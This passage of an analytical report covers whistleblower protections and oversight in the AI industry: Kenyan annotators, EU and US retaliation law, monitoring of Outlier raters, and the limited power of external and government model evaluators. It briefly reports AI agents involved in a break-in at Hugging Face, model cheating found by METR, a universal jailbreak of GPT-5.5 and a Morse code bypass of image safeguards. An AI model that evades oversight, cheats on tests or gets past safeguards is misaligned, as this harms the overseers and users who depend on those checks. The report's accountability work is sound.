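None of this restored anyone's job, and Sama is now closing. In April it said it would continue annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. By November it was selling its assets and blaming lawsuits, according to a letter to creditors reported in Perrigo's (2026) *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Nearly 200 former content moderators were already suing Sama and Meta over earlier work. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a claim by 30 former moderators, one of whom accuses the companies of intimidation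 and of dismissing people who did not comply. A firm in liquidation cannot reinstate anyone and may not be able to pay them, so the Kenyan ruling that such workers can sue Meta directly now matters more. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns for accountability in the technology industry, is asking for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter outsourcing rules, according to Ngugi's (2026) *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*.

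### Articles 19 and 21 of the EU directive

Article 19 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive bans every form of retaliation, including threats and attempts, and lists examples. Some, such as demotion, apply only to employees, but others fit suppliers and freelancers well: ending a contract for goods or services early, causing a loss of business or income, and blacklisting someone through a formal or informal industry-wide agreement.

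The directive's list of forms of retaliation mentions non-renewal only for temporary employment contracts. A freelancer whose services contract expires without renewal would have to rely on "loss of business" or on the general ban. That should be enough, because the directive defines retaliation to include omissions as well as acts, so no longer sending someone tasks or invitations can count. The list also omits loss of access to a model, so a researcher would have to argue that losing access harmed her in her work.

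Under Article 21 of the directive, the reporter must establish that she made a report or public disclosure and then suffered a detriment. The court presumes that the report or disclosure caused the detriment, and whoever took the measure must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". According to the directive's recitals, that means showing that the measure was not linked in any way to the report.

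Neither this rule nor the American proposal discussed below applied to the Sama case. The annotators worked in Kenya for a local supplier, and the client was American. Suppose the office had been in Lisbon and everything else had happened on the same dates.

Data protection is one of the areas the directive lists, so the subject of the annotators' disclosure would qualify. It is less certain that how they disclosed it would qualify, because they went straight to newspapers, which the directive protects only in limited situations. If it did, they could easily show that they spoke in February and lost their jobs in April.

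Sama would have a good defense, since the client had taken the work away. Techweez's *Labor Court Sets Tougher Bar for Firing Workers as Redundant* (2026) reports a recent Kenyan ruling that employers must prove a job truly became unnecessary. Sama would have had little difficulty proving this, because these jobs had become unnecessary.

Meta would have a harder time, because it would need to name the standards, produce the assessment, and preferably show that it had raised the problem before the story appeared. If its real reason was to escape an investigation, it would have to persuade the court that this was unrelated to the people whose disclosure had led to the investigation. At present Meta has given a one-sentence explanation and does not have to support it.

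The annotators would first have to persuade the court that Meta had acted against them, because the contract Meta ended was with Sama. The directive also protects organisations connected with a reporter, so Sama could have brought its own claim, but a supplier that hopes for more work from large technology companies has little reason to sue one.

### The 90-day presumption

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would already make retaliation easier to prove than many laws do. A whistleblower would have to show only that her report was a "contributing factor" in the action taken against her, and the burden of proof would then shift to the employer. Gitau and colleagues want to remove that first step when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. The law would then presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise. They borrow this rule from California's SB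 497.

The Sama redundancy notices came less than seven weeks after publication. Even counting from 1 February, the earliest day the annotators could have spoken to the newspapers that month, the notices came after 74 days and the jobs ended after about 80, both well inside the window.

The claim would still fail under the bill as introduced, because it doesn't protect disclosures to the press and Meta was not the annotators' employer. The amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose on public disclosure and on who counts as an employer would help if Meta could influence the annotators' work under a written contract. It probably could, since a former Sama worker called Grace, quoted by Tech Policy Press, says the staff on Meta's projects did everything in Meta's software and were part of its workflows.

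Neither presumption works well when a sanction falls on a whole workforce. Most of the 1,108 people presumably told the newspapers nothing, so they have no report from which to count 90 days. The EU directive protects colleagues who might suffer because of their connection with the person who reported, but nobody knows whether a court would extend that protection to a thousand people. Those who did speak could use the presumption only by proving that they were the newspapers' unnamed sources, which would mean admitting that they had talked despite their non-disclosure agreements.

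A client can punish an unknown source by ending the contract, without finding out who talked. Whether or not Meta did this, annotators at other firms have seen the order of events, and their colleagues may well press them to keep quiet.

In microtask work, the 90-day rule would also presume retaliation in many cases where a project ended for innocent reasons. Suppose 100 raters report concerns, 20 of them would lose their project within 90 days anyway, and clients retaliate against 5 of the others. The law would presume retaliation in 25 cases, and that presumption would be wrong in 20. These numbers are invented, but with projects that last weeks, the true share of innocent endings could easily be that high or higher.

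A client that closed a project for legitimate reasons could usually rebut the presumption just by showing that it closed the project for everyone, including the 300 raters who had reported nothing. But a client that closed a project to punish one rater for reporting could produce the same evidence, so courts would need to ask when the client first considered ending the work and what it wrote about the decision at the time. A client could also avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91, though the whistleblower could still rely on the "contributing factor" test.

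### Researchers who lose access

A company can punish independent researchers who have no contract with it by banning the ordinary accounts they use to test its models. Around the start of 2024, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films. Midjourney had a legitimate interest in stopping people from copying films, but Southen was demonstrating a fault in its product.

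In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to make two commitments covering good-faith safety research that follows the developer's disclosure rules: not to sue over it (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). Since a developer cannot easily tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same prompts, they suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal suspensions to someone independent.

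A year later, Longpre and colleagues (2025) widened the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at every developer for safety problems as well as security bugs, and a central body to pass reports on. They included the central body because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. The form would also suit raters, who now have to guess what a developer needs to know.

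Developers have adopted the legal safe harbour more readily than the technical one. In 2024 OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic research on model safety. Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith under its disclosure policy, though that policy is mainly about security. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published standard safe-harbour terms for AI research that its customers can adopt. No frontier developer appears to have accepted the full technical safe harbour, in which an outside body decides who may keep an account.

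The distinction matters because developers rarely sue researchers but can easily suspend their accounts. Safe harbours also do little for an organisation that evaluates unreleased models. The organisation depends on the developer to share its next model, and a promise not to sue or suspend does not oblige the developer to share it.

### Monitoring on Outlier

A rater who expects any of these punishments will want to report without the platform noticing, but five complaints over the tracking of Outlier AI trainers suggest how difficult this could be. The privacy group noyb filed them on 27 October 2026 with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, according to Rijo (2026) in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. noyb says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, and names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic among Scale's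 customers. Meta owns 49% of Scale, so a rater who complains about a Meta model on Outlier would be complaining about the platform's largest known owner.

noyb alleges that Outlier runs advertising and analytics trackers while people work, makes them repeat facial identity checks, and leaves requests for their personal data unanswered. The French complaint describes a tool that recorded cursor movements and keyboard input, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Researchers also described activity records from which someone could replay a work session.

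Scale calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It says that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent, and that the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and keep payments accurate. No regulator has ruled on the allegations. Fraud does occur, and AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including Outlier accounts. Scale's argument about consent is weaker. Popular AI points out that, in the notice for its separate screen-monitoring tool, Scale relies on its legitimate interests under EU data protection law, not on consent. Contributors can refuse that tool, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it.

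The tool takes an image of the screen about once a minute, and the image can include other tabs and notifications. If a rater spends five minutes writing to the EU's AI Office in another tab, the message would probably appear in about five images. If the rater spends only 20 seconds pasting an item number into an email, the chance of being captured is roughly one in three. Scale says it deletes ordinary images after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and that the tool does not record keystrokes beyond what is visible on the screen. That limit applies to this tool, not to the trackers in noyb's complaints.

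noyb does not allege that Scale has used any of this to find people who reported a concern. But a rater cannot know what the platform will look for later, so the safest course is to note the item number on paper and write from a personal phone after the session. Even then, the item number could identify her if the developer passes it back to the platform.

Four contributors asked Scale for their data and got no answer, according to noyb. Such requests also matter after a rater reports a problem. EU law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For a rater, that could include the tasks she received, her scores and any flags on her account. If she stopped receiving tasks the day after she wrote to the developer, those records might be the only evidence of when the platform began to treat her differently.

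## What external evaluators and government testers can do when they judge a model unsafe

External evaluators can usually find someone at the developer to tell about a problem, because reporting problems is their job. Getting the developer to act is harder. No developer is known to have given an outside evaluator the power to stop a release, and evaluators often need the developer's permission to publish a warning before the model is released.

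Suppose a researcher at an evaluation organisation has two weeks to test an unreleased model. In the second week, ten days before the launch, she finds that with some persuasion it gives expert help with the hardest steps in making a biological weapon.

### From the agreement to the release

The developer decides whether an outside evaluation happens. As Charnock and colleagues note, OpenAI promises one in its safety framework "when available and feasible", while Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise theirs "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum (2025) recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to the developer's own. The evaluator's power at this stage is to refuse bad terms. A well-known organisation can use that power because a developer would like its name in the launch documents, but the developer can also look for a less demanding evaluator.

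The terms the researcher's organisation signed may already determine what she can do ten days before a launch. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. One requires OpenAI's written approval before any publication. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models, anything the assessor creates by using them, and the contract's terms as confidential. Another lets assessors disclose what a law or court requires, provided they give OpenAI the chance to take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntarily warning a regulator.

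The developer chooses which version of the model the evaluator can access, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the company provides the model's reasoning where evaluators need it to look for deception, and that METR and Apollo Research have used this since GPT-5. An evaluator can ask for more access, but if the developer refuses, she can usually only record the refusal in her report. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to require developers to give a reason for refusing.

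The most powerful thing the researcher can do in practice is tell the developer privately what she found, which she can do the same day. Sometimes the developer acts quickly, as when Anthropic repaired a gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR identified it. But the developer can also dispute the finding, ask for more evidence or do nothing.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This protects the developer's secrets well, but a researcher who is unsure how serious her finding is may have only a couple of colleagues to ask before she reports it. When Nathan Labenz was on OpenAI's red team, he asked friends outside the project, and OpenAI removed him from the team.

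Developers also have a legal reason to be wary of written findings. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer to hear about the weapon result by phone, which would leave the researcher with less proof that she had warned anyone.

The developer then reviews the evaluator's draft and, depending on the contract, can correct facts, remove sensitive details or block publication. Some of this control is plainly necessary for the weapon result.

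The OpenAI excerpt defines an unreleased model as one that is not public on the date the assessor proposes to publish. Many test results therefore stop being confidential under that definition on launch day, which is too late to warn against the launch. Results from an earlier checkpoint, or from a version with fewer safeguards, can stay confidential after launch because the public never gets those versions. OpenAI's written approval is a separate requirement.

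The developer, not the evaluator, decides whether to release the model. The evaluator can decline to endorse the decision, but the developer can still release the model and describe her result in its own words. A false description could expose the developer to liability under the securities and consumer laws that apply to any company.

After the launch, an evaluator can test the public version like any other customer, subject to the terms of service. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three it did alone were all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models and so could not have refused the testing.

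### The terms of three assessments in 2026

Evaluators who work inside a developer's offices can examine more, but their contract still determines what they can disclose. Three of METR's 2026 assessments had quite different terms. Two were embedded assessments. For the third, the Frontier Risk Report, METR collected information from four developers without working in their offices, though the report includes some results from its visit to Anthropic.

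| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One person, three weeks in March | Three people, six days in July and August | METR staff, 16 February to 16 March |
| Subject | Part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents | Seven agreed questions about agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in | Whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin operating without human knowledge or permission |
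| Developer's control over the public report | Redaction of sensitive information | Redaction of anything non-public except the broad scope and terms | Redaction of its own non-public information and a right to withdraw silently, but no right to approve the report |

According to METR, a member of Anthropic's staff started the first of these. It was a one-off with only a tentative plan for a follow-up, so Anthropic was not obliged to let METR back in to check the fixes.

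The OpenAI investigation shows that a developer can settle much of the scope before evaluators arrive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agreement the three reached with OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and added one of its seven questions. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the intruders got, how the behaviour arose in training, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. Someone deciding whether OpenAI could safely keep running such models would want to know most of those things.

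Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. It had planned on two days but invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in their data. Nine of its researchers spoke to them at some length. It supplied about 1,300 transcripts, which it said were unredacted. The investigators could not question the main model involved, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators took no payment.

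Wijk and colleagues also say that OpenAI could redact text and commented more widely on the draft. After those comments, they changed some of the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without the report mentioning it. Readers have to take their word for that, though the evaluators have no obvious reason to lie and quite a strong reason not to.

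OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day, 26 August. It mentions that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. Although the two reports came out together, Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered both and pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

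The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, which can subpoena evidence and publishes its findings without asking the airline. Both judgements seem fair, because six days of investigation under OpenAI's rules gave the public far more information than no investigation would have, but could not have led to a public finding that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate.

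METR had more freedom over publication with the Frontier Risk Report. It sent the four developers a draft a week ahead as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, but did not need their consent to publish. The weakness was that any of the four could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company took part and then withdrew when it saw what the findings were likely to be.

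OpenAI later agreed to a longer assessment. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI had excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, including this monitoring, from the summer investigation.

### Four levels of escalation

When the developer does not act on a finding, someone has to decide whether to take it further. Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for this that an assessment agreement could include.

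With **no formal procedure**, the evaluator reports to the developer, which handles the finding through its ordinary processes. This is the easiest arrangement for a developer to accept, so it may lead to more assessments. METR's public account of its work at Anthropic describes no procedure for cases where the company declines to fix a fault. In the example, the weapon result might reach only the team preparing the launch.

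**A senior employee responsible for safety.** The evaluator must give the findings to a named person, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is formally accountable for the response. This bypasses the team whose work is being examined and requires no new institution. But the officer is still an employee who may have reasons to play down an expensive problem and may not be able to delay a launch.

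Serious or unresolved findings go on to an independent oversight body, such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members may have the authority to overrule management but may not use it, perhaps because they are too close to the company. An evaluator whose visit has ended may also not learn until the next one that nobody fixed the problem, so she may not know there is anything to escalate.

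In the most serious cases, such as a likely breach of law or an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body. This is the only arrangement that still works if the whole company is unwilling to act. However, it exposes the developer to legal and political trouble, and as long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid that risk by not hosting them.

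Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt the first two levels, the senior employee and the oversight body, now and add a government body as the practice matures. That order is realistic, given what companies will sign. They don't say how serious a finding must be to move up a level. Speed would also be a problem. If the safety officer, the board and the government body in the example each took a week, the answer would come after three weeks, 11 days after the model went on sale. An agreement that covers work before a launch would need deadlines measured in days, or a rule that delays the launch until there is an answer.

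All of these arrangements also depend on the evaluation organisation being willing to escalate. The researcher's director might think her evidence is too weak, or might not want a dispute with the developer. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that individual evaluators need whistleblower protection against retaliation by both the developer and their employer. They want agreements to preserve evaluators' existing legal rights, make exceptions to confidentiality and forbid retaliation. They concede that this adds to developers' legal risk and that it is hard to define what an evaluator may report. But the proposed US whistleblower law, as introduced, would not protect such a researcher against the developer, so an American evaluator may have to get this protection by contract.

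### Government testers

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work for government bodies, but neither body is a regulator or can order a company to do anything. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards. Both test unreleased models under voluntary agreements that don't let them block or delay a launch.

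Government testers have specialist knowledge and quick access to people with power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2026 that biological risks may soon follow the cybersecurity risks that the company's Mythos Preview model had revealed. If a government tester got the weapon result, ministers or White House officials could hear about it the same day and call the company's chief executive. Few companies would ignore that call, though no law would require them to do what the officials asked.

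That closeness to politics can also be a disadvantage. The same officials can decide that a finding is inconvenient, and a government can interfere with the testing itself, as the Trump administration did in 2026 when it asked American developers not to share models with the British institute before release.

The institutes publish some of their results, but security and their agreements with developers limit what they can release. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the results about four weeks after Sonnet launched and two weeks after o1 did. CAISI's critical report on DeepSeek in September 2025 covered models it could download without anyone's permission.

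They can also publish results that embarrass a partner. The British institute reported that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI later cited this as an example of thorough testing. However, the finding was about safeguards, and the institute did not tell anyone that OpenAI should keep the model off the market.

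Governments have not settled how much testers should disclose. In notes on a discussion of evaluation practice, UK AISI says that openness about methods risks helping others copy a dangerous capability, and that what to share remains an open question. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends maximum transparency as the default. Even a very open institute would have to leave out most of the method for the weapon result.

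A government tester who thinks her own institute is burying a result has routes of her own, and they differ between the two countries.

In Britain, civil servants have the ordinary protection for whistleblowers described earlier, unless the disclosure is itself a crime. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for them to make damaging disclosures about defence, international relations and certain other subjects, and there is no public interest defence. Details of how a model helps with weapons could well fall under the Act. A tester can raise a concern inside her department with a manager or a nominated officer. If it involves the Civil Service Code, which requires honesty and impartiality, she can then go to the independent Civil Service Commission. The code would cover an instruction to misstate a test result, but probably not a minister's decision not to act against a company.

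In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees, and the subjects they may report include a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Federal agencies' confidentiality agreements must state that they do not override these rights. But the act does not protect a public disclosure that a statute specifically prohibits, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal, without legal authority, business secrets they learned at work. A CAISI tester would be much safer going to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblowers' cases, than going public, because reports to those offices are protected even if they contain such secrets.

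A government tester faces a further difficulty because the danger comes from a private company. In *Aviles v. MSPB* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover a tax official's report of wrongdoing by a company with no government involvement. It is unclear whether other courts would apply that ruling to a danger to the public. The tester would do better to report what her agency did with the result, for example that managers had ignored or altered it.

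The European Commission has stronger powers than either institute. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine those that refuse. An evaluator who wants a public authority to act on a model sold in Europe therefore has most reason to write to the Commission's AI Office, though her confidentiality terms may still prevent this, particularly if she works outside the EU.

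### New duties to let outsiders in

Until recently, developers could choose to have no outside scrutiny. New duties are changing that, but most of them concern whether a company keeps its own promises.

Illinois's SB 315 has the firmest wording. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that large frontier developers "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with its section on safety frameworks. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor could report that the developer had skipped a test it promised to run, but if the framework permits the release of a model that helps with weapons, the developer may release it and still pass the audit. A yearly audit would also usually come too late to affect a particular launch.

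The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more relevant to the researcher's problem because it concerns evaluations of the model itself. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent external evaluators test their most advanced models. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for suitable evaluators in good time and found none. Signatories must also include available reports from these evaluators in the safety report they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. The weapon result could therefore reach an authority with real powers without the researcher breaking her contract, if her organisation has written it down and the developer does not consider it too confidential to pass on.

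Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone knows what standards the auditors should check against.

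The chief executives' promises go further on access. Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, with continuing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk team. He proposed letting developers redact secrets but not findings that merely make them look bad. Sam Altman's promise for OpenAI, described earlier, was similar. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Nobody outside these companies can enforce the promises, but an evaluator can still use them in a negotiation by asking why her contract is worse than what the chief executive announced.

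### Dependence on the next invitation

A researcher who publicly warns about a model may not get to test the next one, so her organisation has a reason to stay silent even if the law allows it to speak.

Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But it uses developers' models extensively for free. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth in six days. METR had raised $71 million in commitments by August, so it could pay for that use if it had to, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the developer did not want it to see.

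METR says its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report, including the right to withdraw silently, and made it slow to object to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the summary wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

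Staying silent can even look like the responsible choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator's private reports get three serious faults repaired each year. A public warning would have a 20% chance of stopping a dangerous release and a 50% chance of ending the evaluator's access for two years. On average the warning would prevent three repairs (0.5 × 6), so it would be worthwhile only if the release would do more than 15 times as much harm as one of those faults (3 ÷ 0.2). A model that helps build a biological weapon would easily exceed that threshold, but one that is merely worse than its developer claims would not. An evaluator who repeats this calculation at every launch could stay silent for years.

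The calculation leaves out how public silence affects the private reports. A developer repairs faults partly because it doesn't want them publicized. If it learns that the evaluator never goes public, it loses that reason, and the three repairs a year may fall to two or one.

Evaluators can also agree on shared terms, which makes it harder for a developer to replace them with a quieter competitor. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions for independence, including full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest and no payment that depends on the result. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, applies principles based on the forum's AEF-1 standard to all its assessments. If all the competent evaluators insist on the same terms, a developer can't get looser ones by switching. There are still few such organisations,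 which makes agreement easier but also means that losing even one to a dispute would hurt.

Other industries deal with dependence by limiting who inspects and for how long. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before taking a job with a developer they assessed or with its competitors. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. The drawback of rotation in AI is that each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and few people could do it.

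Legal duties to use outside evaluators protect those evaluators most when they leave the developer fewer ways to refuse. Under the EU code, a company that has to find an independent evaluator for its next model will be more reluctant to drop one that criticised its last, though it can still choose another. Protection would be stronger if the evaluator's contract ran for several years, or if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

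The public record so far offers some evidence that evaluators can speak up without losing access. METR published its findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI invited METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in a month later, and again for the three weeks that METR described in October. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the break-in to the US Senate, and OpenAI still included METR in the round of assessments that began in November. However, OpenAI could tolerate these criticisms, and METR had not asked it to withhold a model. There is no public case of an evaluator telling a frontier developer not to release a model, seeing the model released anyway, and then asking to test the next one.

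## Staff of cloud and commercial partners as witnesses

Engineers at a partner company see a model because their employer sells it, rather than at the developer's invitation, as evaluators do. They also learn things that developers rarely show to raters. Someone who schedules a launch knows the date and may notice that an approval hasn't arrived. Someone who sets up a large customer's account knows which safety filters are on. Staff who investigate misuse can see what customers do with the model.

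Partners also run their own tests. Microsoft spent July 2025 red-teaming xAI's Grok 4 before offering it to cloud customers, according to *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. An anonymous source called some early results "very ugly", and Microsoft planned a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch. If Microsoft had gone ahead with a general launch, its testers would have known what the company had seen before the launch.

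Engineers at cloud and commercial partners have a salary, a reporting hotline and the legal rights of employees. But another company may be responsible for the decision that worries them, and their employer and that company can each refer them to the other.

### Shane Jones and the image generator

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested image generators on his own initiative. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. His letters, collected in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), and reporting by GeekWire show whom he told.

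| Date | Recipient | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | His managers, then Microsoft's security incident system | The security team closed the case the same day and suggested OpenAI's website |
| 9 December | OpenAI, through its website | None by 14 December, he says |
| 14 December | OpenAI's board, in an open letter on LinkedIn | Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it, he says |
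| 30 January 2024 | Two senators, a congressman and Washington state's attorney general | Public statements from both companies; he later met Senate staff |
| 14 February | Senior leaders, on an internal Microsoft forum | More than 70,000 views |
| 6 March | A committee of Microsoft's board, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The FTC confirmed receipt; Microsoft soon blocked some prompts |

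The security team explained that it watched for threats to Microsoft's network and accounts, and that this report concerned neither. That may have accurately described its job, but Microsoft was offering a product built on the model under its own name. Jones also wrote to the company's Office of Responsible AI at a shared address that reached five employees, and he received no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team.

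Jones says his manager told him to delete the LinkedIn letter immediately and said the legal department would email a justification. Jones deleted the letter but says he never received the justification. Microsoft did not address the demand in its statements to GeekWire. In March, Jones still did not know whether Microsoft had passed the letter to OpenAI's board, where Microsoft then had a non-voting observer. Microsoft gave up that seat in July 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would instead hold regular meetings with partners and investors, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety. An engineer with a concern would still need someone at his company to raise it at those meetings.

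Both companies said they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not get past their safeguards. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had shared Jones's report with OpenAI, and that it had recommended its internal channels to him before he went public. Jones replied by quoting the message that had closed his case. The public record does not show whether the technique worked.

His March complaint is easier to assess. He sent Microsoft's board committee more than 200 images and said that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women. OpenAI had disclosed a similar tendency in the model in October 2023. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reports Jones's view that ChatGPT users did not get the same results because OpenAI put different safeguards around the model. If he is right, the tendency came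 from OpenAI's model, and Microsoft's product failed to catch it. Either company could test its own part and answer truthfully without addressing the other's.

Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer. Jones had asked the company to at least add warnings and raise the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+", but he said in March that it had done neither. *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that two days after the FTC letter, Microsoft was blocking prompts such as "pro choice" and refusing requests for images of children playing assassins with rifles, but the tool still produced violent car crash scenes.

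Jones kept his job. AIWI's *Shane Jones* says OpenAI met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for finding that requests in Morse code could produce images the system refused in English. He arguably gave OpenAI too little time by publishing after five days, since even the EU's rules allow a company seven days to acknowledge a report. But he had no case open at Microsoft by then, and the product was already in use.

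### GPT-4 in India

Another dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI concerned a missing approval. The companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and used them for GPT-4.

The public first heard otherwise in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, spoke to the New York Times. In the story, which the NZ Herald republished, he said that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement,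 which put about $1.7 million of his equity at risk.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

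That confirmation, as Madhyamam reports it, does not mention the board. The best evidence on the missing review is sworn testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her saying that Microsoft had deployed the model in India before the board evaluated it. Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to set a strong precedent for more powerful models.

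Other details have weaker support. The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. It also reported that Tasha McCauley, then a board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Sam Altman had not mentioned it. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal had reported in 2023 that OpenAI warned Microsoft about putting unreleased GPT-4 technology into Bing. That warning fits the New Yorker's account but does not show that the board had withheld approval in India.

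Everyone named here as a source for the missing approval came from OpenAI. The Microsoft engineers who ran the test must have known which model it used and when it started, well over a year before the public did, but they may not have known that a review was due. If one of them had asked, a manager could have said that the board had approved the test, and the engineer might have had no way to check. Even executives can have this problem. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). A joint board could reduce the problem by posting its decisions where launch staff at both companies can read them.

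### Claude, Palantir and the Maduro operation

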